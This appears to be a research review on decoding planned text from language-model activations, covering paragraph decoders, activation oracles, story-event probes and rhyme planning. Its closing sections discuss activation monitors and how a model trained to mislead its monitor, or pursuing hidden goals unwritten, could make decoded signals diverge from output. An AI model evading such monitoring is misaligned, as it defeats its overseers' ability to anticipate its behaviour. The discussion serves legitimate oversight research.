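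Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the historical period of a book, the age group of a blogger and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when given the document itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. So the information was in the text, and Qwen had computed some of it but could not report it when asked directly.

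Activations also depend on the model's weights, which contain general knowledge that any good language model shares and habits particular to that model. If most of Llama's health essays end with advice to see a doctor, its activations near the end of an essay may reflect this habit. A text-only predictor can learn the same habit if it is trained on Llama's essays, but may not if it is trained on other people's. The strongest text-only predictor is Llama itself, which can recompute every activation from the text and then write a continuation. Regeneration does this, so a decoder can outperform only text-only predictors that are weaker or use less compute.

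### Predicting the events of a story

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* made this comparison for stories, using predictors given only the preceding text. Researchers at KAIST in South Korea prompted four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters (OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B) with "Write a long story" and kept 500 stories from each. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.9, so the same prompt led to many different stories.

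Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, divided the 2,000 stories into 23,355 main events, about 12 per story. It labelled each event by whether something changed inside a character (internal), between characters (social) or in the world around them (world-state). An event can have more than one label. The labels don't specify what happens in the plot, so a reconciliation and a betrayal both count as social events.

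Three people checked the labels on 30 of OLMo's stories without knowing which passages GPT-6 Sol had picked. A majority accepted 91.9% of the 270 events GPT-6 Sol had picked as main events. They also accepted 4.9% of passages chosen as obvious non-events and 28.6% of passages with minor actions, so the distinction between main and minor events is somewhat unclear. For the 175 events that all three accepted, which are probably the clearer cases, agreement between GPT-6 Sol's labels and the majority's ranged from κ = 0.63 for internal changes to 0.85 for changes in the world.

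The experimenters took the hidden state from one layer at the end of each event and trained linear probes (logistic regressions) to predict the labels of the next event, the one after it, and so on. They trained the probes on 300 stories per model, used 100 to choose the layer and other settings, and tested on the last 100.

The text-only predictors used the same kind of regression on the same stories, but their input was a gemini-embedding-2 (Google) embedding of the text up to the same point. There were two main versions. One embedded the whole text at once, and the other split it at the ends of events and averaged the embeddings of the pieces. Neither input included the prompt, but this withheld no useful information because every story had the same prompt.

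The score was average precision. Suppose a probe ranks four positions by how likely a social event is to come next, and a social event follows only those ranked first and third. Precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, for an average of 0.83. A predictor with no information scores the share of positive cases. The table gives this score averaged over the three labels for the next event.

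| Input to the predictor | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.701 | 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.656 |
| Embedding of the whole text | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.575 |
| Average of embedded pieces | 0.611 | 0.602 | 0.660 | 0.567 |
| Embedding of the last three sentences | 0.622 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.590 |
| Weighted counts of words and word pairs | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.528 |
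| Length of the story so far | 0.541 | 0.520 | 0.590 | 0.513 |
| None | 0.472 | 0.430 | 0.473 | 0.466 |

The hidden state beats the better of the two main text predictors by 0.041 to 0.090, and all these differences are statistically significant. If we also include the embedding of the last three sentences in the comparison, the lead is slightly smaller (0.034 to 0.081), but the significance tests did not cover that embedding.

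The preceding text also provides most of the hidden state's advantage over no information. The better main text predictor recovers 57% to 81% of that advantage, depending on the model. Even two numbers giving the length of the story so far recover 25% to 42%. Stories probably contain different kinds of events near the beginning and the end, so a probe can do fairly well by estimating how far along the story is.

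### Decodable four events ahead, but not better than from text

The hidden states predicted event types significantly better than a predictor with no information for at least four events ahead in every model, and nine in Gemma. On the decodability definition, these models plan several events ahead. The case for planning is weaker when the hidden states are compared with text. This table gives the hidden state's lead over the better of the two main text predictors, with negative numbers where the text did better.

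| Events ahead | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.008 | −0.014 | −0.014 |
| 4 | 0.026 | −0.017 | −0.022 | −0.019 |

The hidden state's lead is significant against both text predictors only for the next event. For Mistral at five events ahead, the better text predictor scored 0.057 higher than the hidden state, and the difference between the hidden state and one of the two text predictors was significant. OLMo's hidden state had a small lead at two to four events ahead, which could be real but too small to confirm with 100 test stories.

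The experimenters suggest that a story's characters, relationships and unresolved conflicts make some kinds of later event more likely without determining which comes next. A reader of the text can use these clues too. The hidden state seems to offer an advantage over the text only for the event the model is about to write. That event usually starts nearby, since the average gap between events is 344 characters. Some of the advantage may therefore come from information about the next few words, which *Future Lens* and later studies had already found in hidden states.

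According to the paper, this advantage shows only that a linear probe can extract the information more easily from the hidden states than from these particular embeddings, and the text may still contain the information. The embeddings came from a general-purpose model with no training on these stories, so a stronger text predictor, such as a language model fine-tuned to forecast events from the text, might close the gap.

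Another useful control would be to predict OLMo's next event from the hidden states of a different language model, such as Gemma, given the same story. If Gemma's states predicted the event as well as OLMo's own, the advantage over the text alone would come from how language models represent text in general, and we would learn little about any preparation specific to OLMo.

The data also have limits. All the stories come from one short English prompt and one temperature. GPT-6 Sol supplied all the labels, and people checked only those for OLMo's stories. Few stories are long enough to test distant events, and only 5 to 12 per model remain at the greatest distance.

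### Steering the stories

The experimenters also tested whether the direction found by a probe could change the stories. They took the probe for social events, converted its weights into a vector v of length 1, and added or subtracted a multiple of it at one layer, at the last token of the prompt and every token after that:

h ← h ± αv

The size of α was k times the normal variation along v at the end of a story's first event. OLMo wrote 100 stories for each condition, and GPT-6 Sol labelled them with the conditions hidden.

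At k = 16, adding the vector raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At k = 32, the changes were +26 and −33 points. A random direction of the same strength also lowered the share, by 7 to 8 points, so some of the drop comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Adding the vector also reduced the shares of the other two kinds of event, and at k = 32 it left 7 of the 100 outputs without a recognisable event.

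The same method failed in Gemma, even though its probe for social events was about as accurate as OLMo's and further above the no-information score. At k = 8, both adding and subtracting the vector reduced social events, and most of the text was badly degraded. At higher strengths, none of the 30 stories in either direction contained an event. An accurate probe therefore doesn't guarantee a direction that controls the output. The failure might also come from which layer was chosen or how the vector was applied, and comparing two models can't separate these explanations.

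Even the success in OLMo is little evidence about whether activations reveal more than the preceding text. Steering the model towards social events at every token shows that the direction can influence a story, but not that the state at the end of one event normally determines the next event.

### Text inversion

The same objection applies to activation oracles, which are models that describe activations. An oracle can answer from text it has recovered from the activation, a problem called text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), attributes this problem to the oracles' training, which is mostly predicting nearby tokens. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also names text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

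How much text a decoder can recover depends on how many activations it receives. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a model given all of Llama 3's activations for a passage reproduced the passage almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 95. The better of two models given a single activation scored only 13, though its output often resembled the original in meaning and structure. A paragraph decoder usually reads a single position, so it has little chance of copying the earlier text, but it may need only the topic to guess what comes next.

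A forum post on the same experiments as Jakkli's paper, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes several tests in which nearby text does not help. In one, Qwen3-32B received either a complete problem or one with a necessary fact missing. The experimenters then looked for neutral phrases that appeared in its reasoning in both cases, such as "That means we only need to", so that the words were identical but the activations came from different situations. The activation oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

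In another test, the oracle had to predict whether Qwen would answer A or B, using the tokens just before the response. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test used only about 20 prompts, so it could not have detected a weak signal.

The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why Qwen was about to backtrack in its reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. The experimenters then removed the cases where a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300. When they edited the earlier reasoning so that Qwen backtracked for a different reason, the oracle's answer sometimes changed correctly, but every such answer repeated a keyword from just before the probed tokens.

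Some results favour the oracle. When the experimenters slightly steered Qwen towards talking like a pirate, its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the steering, but a language model reading the text did not. The steering altered the activations from outside, so the preceding text no longer determined them and the inequality did not apply.

A second problem is that an oracle is a capable language model. On questions about topics censored in China, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, because it had learned the facts during training. Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include a run without activations and tasks that text inversion can't solve. Karvonen and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem by choosing evaluation tasks whose answers are absent from the input text.

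### The same text and three different words

Some activations reveal information that isn't in the text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied fine-tuned copies of four open models. Each copy was trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They described the copies' activations using published NLAs for the original models. These NLAs had not been trained on the copies.

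The three copies of each model received the same prompts, none of which contained any of the three secret words. A copy's own secret word appeared in its descriptions at 12% to 25% of prompt positions, depending on the model, while another copy's word appeared at no more than 2.8%. For example, at one position in the same prompt to Gemma-3-12B, the description mentioned the moon for the first copy, a ship for the second, and snow for the third.

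Torrielli and colleagues conclude that text inversion can't explain this, since the same text would lead to the same answer. Their conclusion holds for these descriptions. The secret word appears in only 3 of the 384 transcripts. The describers' knowledge can't explain the difference either, because the three copies of each base model shared one describer.

The result is compatible with the inequality, because the three copies are different models. If M stands for the model's weights, the activation depends on both the text and M, and the limit becomes

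I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; X, M)

The word came from M. Someone who doesn't know how a model was trained can therefore learn things from its activations that they couldn't learn from the prompt. This fits Denamganaï's argument that a monitor with access to activations can outperform one with just the transcript, but only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle.

Each copy's secret word never changes, so it can't help distinguish one of that copy's future paragraphs from another. A text-only predictor trained on enough of the copy's output could also learn that the copy keeps hinting at the moon. Since the copies learned never to write the word, finding it reveals a hidden subject rather than upcoming text.

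### The control missing from paragraph decoding

Pochinkov and colleagues studied one Llama model with known weights and no secret training, so the full inequality applies to their experiments. They argue that if a model holds information about its future text, a decoder that reads the model's internal state should outperform baselines that don't. But their blank and cheat-K baselines also lack the preceding text. When the autoencoder map beats them, it may do so because it has information about the essay's topic.

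Regeneration uses the preceding text, but it also uses all of Llama, so no baseline shows how well a simple predictor could do from the text alone. The change of topic in the 2024 Gemma experiment only partly avoids this problem, because the prompt had already named the second topic.

The missing test would replace the map's input and keep everything else the same:

1. For each paragraph break in the data, collect the text Llama had read up to that point, including the writing task.
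2. Turn this text into a vector e with a text embedding model.
3. Train a linear map from e to the SONAR vector of the next paragraph, ŝ = We + b, with the same squared error as before.
4. Decode the predicted vectors with SONAR and score the results on the same test paragraphs as the original map.
5. Train another map on the embedding and the activations together.

The last step is the most informative. If the combined map predicts no better than the text map, the activations add nothing to e that a linear map can use. The original map explained about 22% of the variance in the next paragraph's vector. If the text map explained 18% and the combined map 24% (invented figures), the activations would add 6 percentage points, and the text alone would account for most of the original map's result.

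A weak embedding would make the activations look better than they are. A single vector for a long essay may miss a recent change of direction, so the test should also try the last few sentences and an average over paragraphs, as the narrative study did. The activations also have an advantage in size, since they contain 73,728 numbers, 24 times as many as an embedding of 3,072. One could offset this by compressing the activations to the same width or giving the text map several embeddings. All paragraphs from an essay should go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise both maps could benefit from having been trained on the same subject.

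The continuation decoder needs a different control because it has no trained map. One could give Llama only the paragraph before the break, with no activation, and have it write the next paragraph. If this scored as well as a transplant, the preceding paragraph would be enough to explain the decoder's performance.

No published study appears to have run the test with the linear map. The sentence-level models of Barrault, Dragunov and their colleagues come close because they predict the next SONAR vector from those of earlier sentences. But they use different texts and far larger networks, and nobody compared them with a map from activations to the same targets.

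In the narrative study, text embeddings recovered more than half of what the hidden states could predict about the next event. Event labels are much simpler than paragraphs, but if the same holds for paragraphs, the map would still get much of its score for subject without the activations. The activations would be more likely to help predict what the text leaves open, such as which aspect of migraine comes next or whether the essay is about to end. This gain would barely change scores for general subject, so the comparison should also include a matching test among paragraphs of the same essay.

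## Where the information sits and whether the model uses it as a plan

Comparing decoders with text-only predictors shows how much the activations add, but not where in the model the information sits, when it gets there or what the model does with it. In 2025, Pochinkov and colleagues studied the first two questions with the continuation decoder, which moves saved activations into an otherwise empty prompt. They applied it to texts generated by Gemma-2-9B in which the second paragraph changes the subject.

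### Mixing the layers of two runs

Two prompts each asked for 50 words about cleaning a house. One went on to request 50 words about polycystic kidney disease (A), and the other 50 words about monster trucks (B). Pochinkov and colleagues saved the activations at the paragraph break in both runs and combined them, taking the layers up to K from one run and the layers above K from the other:

h*(ℓ) = h_A(ℓ) if ℓ ≤ K, and h_B(ℓ) if ℓ > K

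They also made the opposite combination. For each hybrid, they generated 64 texts and measured how similar the closest one was to each run's second paragraph. As K increases from 0 to 42, the topic of the generated text changes from monster trucks to kidney disease, and the layers where this change happens are the ones that matter to the output.

The first 25 layers changed similarity by less than 0.05. Layers 25 to 35 had the largest effect, between 0.15 and 0.25. The last layer added about 0.1, which Pochinkov and colleagues attribute to its direct control over the first new token. They conclude that information relevant to planning is concentrated 60% to 80% of the way through the model. In *Future Lens*, later tokens were easiest to read halfway through the model.

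The test identifies only the layers at which later tokens read the subject from the break. Later tokens can get information from the break only through attention, and attention in each layer reads the vector that the layer below produced there. If the early layers have no effect, the subject may not be present at the break yet, or it may be there in a form that later tokens don't use. The test also used only one pair of topics, kidney disease and monster trucks. They are so different that a change of subject is easy to detect, but one pair can't show that the same layers matter for other subjects.

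The weights of the autoencoder map are weak evidence about how the information arrives. Their average size per layer (the Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squares) was 3.56 for attention outputs and 3.39 for MLP outputs. A higher figure for attention would make sense, because attention is the component that could bring a subject over from the prompt. But the difference is less than half the standard deviation of either figure, and large weights don't always mean important inputs.

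### Before, at and after the paragraph break

To find when the next topic appears, Pochinkov and colleagues decoded the activations at every token from ten positions before the break to ten after it, with 64 continuations for each position. They averaged the results over 20 topic pairs and also reported one pair separately, a paragraph about blockchain followed by one about ancient Mayan architecture.

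| Position of the activation | Similarity to blockchain | Similarity to Mayan architecture | Similarity to the second topic, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 0.45–0.55 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.12 |
| At the break | 0.20–0.30 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.48 |
| After the break | 0.10–0.20 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.65 |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that Gemma is "relatively myopic" and plans a paragraph only when it reaches the break before it. They take this as some evidence that the results for whole-document outlines were weak because of a lack of planning, not because the linear map failed. However, those outlines came from a different model, Llama.

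The rise after the break is easy to explain without planning. By then Gemma has begun the second paragraph, so the decoder can pick up the topic from words already in the text.

The low score before the break is harder to interpret. An activation from the middle of a sentence makes the model finish that sentence, which is about the first topic, so the activation could contain information about the second topic that doesn't appear in the decoded text. A probe trained to predict the second topic from the same positions would help to test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

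The prompt also named both topics, so Gemma did not need to carry the second one through the first paragraph. A model that has to choose its next topic itself might do so earlier.

### Inserting a break where none belongs

The model could retrieve the next topic at the paragraph break because it is a break, or only because the first paragraph is complete there. To tell these apart, Pochinkov and colleagues replaced other tokens near the transition with a double newline and decoded the activations at the inserted break.

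The break gave a similarity to the second paragraph of 0.62 at its original position, 0.45 when inserted five tokens early, and 0.31 when inserted five tokens late. The ordinary tokens before the break averaged 0.12.

The last figure should have matched the 0.48 from the earlier test, because replacing a break with a break changes nothing. With 20 pairs of topics, the gap of 0.14 looks too large for chance, so something else about the two tests probably differed. But the increase from 0.12 to 0.45 is more than twice as large as the gap, so a difference of that size would not explain all of it.

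The result suggests that the break triggers retrieval of the next topic. The text before the inserted token is unchanged, and the first paragraph is about something else, so the second topic almost certainly comes from the request in the prompt. On this reading, the break causes the model to attend back to the request and retrieve the topic then, rather than consult a stored plan for the next paragraph.

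The late insertions fit this account too. A break inserted five tokens into the second paragraph may indicate that the paragraph is over, and the request doesn't specify what should follow it. The model may then prepare for something else, which would explain why the similarity falls well below the 0.65 for ordinary tokens after the transition.

Alternatively, the inserted break may make the topic easier to decode without causing the model to retrieve it. An activation from a break, unlike one from the middle of a sentence, puts the model in a state to start a new paragraph. Inserting a full stop or an unrelated word at the same position would show whether the effect is specific to breaks. The results also varied a lot from token to token, and Pochinkov and colleagues claim only that a break can cause a plan to form "in certain cases".

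### Preparation and by-products

Information about later text can end up in an activation for two reasons. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the present one. With *breadcrumbs*, the features that help with the present token are also useful for later ones. The terms come from *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, in which Wu, Morris and Levine measured pre-caching by training models with no incentive to do it.

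In ordinary training, the error at one token also adjusts the computation at all earlier tokens. If ℓ_j is the loss at token j and θ_i stands for the weights as used at token i, the total gradient is

gradient = Σ_i Σ_(j ≥ i) ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

The terms with j > i reward computation at token i for reducing the loss at a later token j. Myopic training keeps only the terms with j = i. A myopic model can still attend to earlier tokens, but its training never rewarded it for computing information at those tokens for later use. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, indicates how much pre-caching helps.

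Wu, Morris and Levine first confirmed that transformers can learn to pre-cache, using an artificial task with random numbers x_n and a random switch z_n:

y_n = z_n · [sin(10 x_(n−1)) + … + sin(10 x_(n−10))] + (1 − z_n) · x_n

When the switch is off, the model only has to repeat the current number. When it is on, the model needs the sines of the last ten numbers, which are hard to compute all at once. Ordinary two-layer models learned to compute each sine as soon as the number appeared, even when the switch was on only 1% of the time. Their loss was at most 0.096, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26.

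On natural text the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of context from breadcrumbs alone. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to Pythia 2.8B. But these experiments used sequences of 64 tokens, which are too short to measure preparation for a paragraph far ahead.

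The breadcrumb explanation fits the results at the paragraph break well. The first words of a new paragraph depend on its topic, so retrieving the topic at the break helps the model predict the next token. The topic also shapes the following 50 words, but this may be a by-product.

### Two causal conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decodability is not enough to establish planning. Their counterexample is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but continuing the sequence requires no planning. They accept that a model plans for a word only if it has an internal representation of that word that meets two conditions:

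- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write the word at least two tokens later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues "is Austin". It may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would probably write "is" whatever the capital was.

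Hanna and Ameisen looked for cases where the word in between does depend on the later one. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the answer "accountant" requires "an" before it. In a similar task about animals, the model has to write "is" if one animal remains and "are" if more than one does. They tested five Qwen-3 models in detail, and the table shows how often the models chose the less common form when it was correct.

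| Model size | "an" | "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Rarely or never |
| 4B | Sometimes | Slightly below chance |
| 8B | More often | Always |
| 14B | Over 80% of the time | Always |

The smaller models could do the arithmetic in the animal task but failed because they did not use the answer to choose the verb. When the experimenters supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, as in "there are 1 dog".

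To test for causation, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, networks that imitate a model's MLPs but represent their activity with a few active features, most of which have a recognisable meaning. In Qwen-3 14B, a feature for accounting was active before the model wrote "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases the model had got wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The intervention also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

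These results meet both conditions, but the lead-up is only one word. Results were weaker on a third task, which involved Spanish articles. No model wrote the less common article "la" more than 60% of the time when it was correct, and few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen infer that models learn to plan task by task rather than through one general mechanism.

### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming couplet leaves more room for preparation, since the second line has to lead naturally to its last word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with the carrot line later used to test natural language autoencoders. Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the newline before this line, they found features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit".

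When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed both the last word and the words before it, which no longer compared his hunger to an animal. They could also make the line end in "green" by inserting a feature for that word, although it doesn't rhyme. This is evidence for both forward and backward planning at a newline, but it comes from a handful of examples in a model that outsiders cannot inspect.

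Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from one sound to another, they averaged the activations for 85 first lines with each sound and took the difference:

s = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards rhymes with "light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model rhymed correctly.

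To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance, although nothing in the prompt now required a rhyme. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and starts in models with as few as one billion parameters.

This conclusion depends on where the steering took place. In most models it worked best at the last word of the first line, the word the second line must rhyme with. A model with no plan could write most of the second line and only then use that word to produce a rhyme, so altering the word's activation would change its rhyme too. The test with the missing word is better evidence, but a shared subject could explain part of the result. A first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness,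 and "light" is a natural way to end it.

Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 retrieves the rhyme sound near the end of the second line, when features that signal the approaching end direct attention to the end of the first line. When the researchers weakened the original rhyme's features and strengthened those of another rhyme, the 8B and 14B models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This effect is substantial, since the 14B model normally rhymes only about 60% of the time, and it shows forward planning.

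Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether steering had changed the words before the rhyme in a way that made the new rhyme more likely. They gave each model the start of a line written under steering or the start of the original line, and steered it towards the new rhyme in both cases. The model was equally likely to reach the new rhyme from either start, so the words written under steering had not helped. They conclude that these models do little backward planning in couplets, apart from short phrases such as "in the night".

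The two studies disagree partly because their tests differ. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line contains any clue to its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether steering produces a line that leads up to the new rhyme better than the original line did. The second test is stricter, so a weak effect could pass only the first.

### The newline and the last word

Ma and Rui compared the two positions directly in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Their probes could decode the coming rhyme at the newline, and in each family the signal was stronger in the largest model than in the smallest. But on web text, the same kind of probe did no better than word frequencies at eight tokens ahead, the average distance from the newline to the rhyme.

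The newline's activations could contain the rhyme because the newline attends to the word before it, even if no later token reads the rhyme from there. Ma and Rui therefore ran the model on two versions of a line, such as one ending in "fright" and one in "fear", and copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. If the next line then rhymed with "fear", the copied activations must have influenced the choice. They used five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the activations at one position in every layer.

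| Model | Replacing the last word | Replacing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied heavily on the newline. In the other 13 models, replacing it changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. Size alone doesn't explain the exception, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large.

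In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, replacing one layer at a time showed that the last word determined the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62. After that, its influence fell and the newline's rose, peaking at 63% at layer 33. The 95% confidence interval for this peak is wide, from 48% to 78%, because there were only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui traced the change to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the newline. Moving only the information these heads copy changed the rhyme 57% of the time.

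This is strong evidence that Gemma-3-27B uses rhyme information at the newline, but it concerns only forward planning. Ma and Rui measured the rhyme at the end of the line and did not test whether the earlier words in the line had adapted to that rhyme.

### Is the paragraph break the right place to read?

The paragraph decoders also read a newline, the double one between paragraphs. The rhyme studies suggest that information at such a token can be easy to decode but have almost no effect on what the model writes. In Ma and Rui's table, replacing the newline never changed the rhyme for the 3B Llama, a model of the same family and size as the one in the 2025 paragraph experiments.

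Success with the continuation decoder shows that the information at the break can shape a paragraph, but not that it normally does. The transplant puts that information into an empty prompt, where the model has no other source for the topic.

Another experiment by Hanna and Ameisen shows how much this difference can matter. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. A probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which of four animals the model would choose. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in Llama-3 8B, where guessing would give about 0.25. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at that token in every layer with those from a different story. The continuation decoder makes the same replacement, but without the rest of the prompt in place. The model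 switched to the other story's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and most often its choice did not change.

Nobody seems to have run this test on paragraph breaks. It would need two prompts with the same first topic and different second topics, such as the pair about kidney disease and monster trucks. The experimenter would copy the activations at the break from one run into the other and leave the rest of the context unchanged. If the second paragraph still followed the prompt in its context, the model would be taking the topic from that prompt, and the break would only be a convenient place to read it.

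The result could differ between rhymes and paragraph topics because the word that determines a rhyme is right next to the newline, while the request for an essay may be hundreds of tokens before a paragraph break. A model might benefit more from collecting scattered information in one place for a long essay than for a rhyme. Until someone tests this, a decoder should also read other positions, including the end of the last sentence and the words in the prompt that name the topic.

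### Does a monitor need a causal plan?

The decodability definition avoids most of this dispute, and Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet established how far their signals are causal. For monitoring, they have a good reply to the demand for causal evidence. A falling barometer gives useful warning of a storm without causing it, and a monitor likewise only has to predict what a model will write, whether or not the model uses the activation that the monitor reads.

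The animal experiment supports this reply. In some models, the probe predicted the animal much better than chance, although replacing the activations it read had little effect. That small effect would not have mattered to someone who only wanted to predict the animal.

However, such a prediction is reliable only while the activation matches the output. Ma and Rui replaced the newline activations in Llama-3.1-70B with those from the "fear" run. A probe at the newline would then probably predict a rhyme with "fear", but the model switches to that rhyme only 2% of the time. In Gemma-3-27B, where the newline matters, the rhyme changes in 67% of cases, so the same prediction would usually be right.

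A monitor wouldn't ordinarily encounter swapped activations, but fine-tuning, an unusual prompt, or training that rewards a model for misleading its monitor could also make the information that can be decoded differ from the information the model uses. A warning would be most valuable in these situations. If the model's output depends on a representation, the model would have a harder time changing that representation without also changing the output.

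Timing also limits what a monitor can gain from reading activations. In the position test, the next topic became decodable only at the break, just before the model began to write about it. The decoders scored about the same as cheat-5, so a monitor could get about as much information from the next five to ten tokens as from the activations. Waiting for those tokens would be too late only if they could already do harm.

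The reply also does not cover everything that Pochinkov and colleagues hope to learn from a decoder. What they call a model's "original intentions" may include options that the model represents but does not use. Haiku had several rhymes available at the newline and wrote only one. If a decoder had reported "habit" when Haiku went on to write "rabbit", it could have described the model's state correctly despite mispredicting the text. Only an intervention, such as suppressing "rabbit", can show that "habit" was a real alternative.

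Hanna and Ameisen insist on causal tests for a related reason. They worry about models that pursue hidden goals without writing them down, which a monitor of the finished text could miss. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but planning ability improved with size.

An experimenter could test a paragraph monitor for the weakness that the swapped activations reveal. After the model finishes its first paragraph, the experimenter would change the second topic in the request but keep the old activations at the paragraph break. If the model then wrote about the new topic while the decoder still predicted the old one, the monitor would be reading a record of the earlier request, which the model no longer followed.
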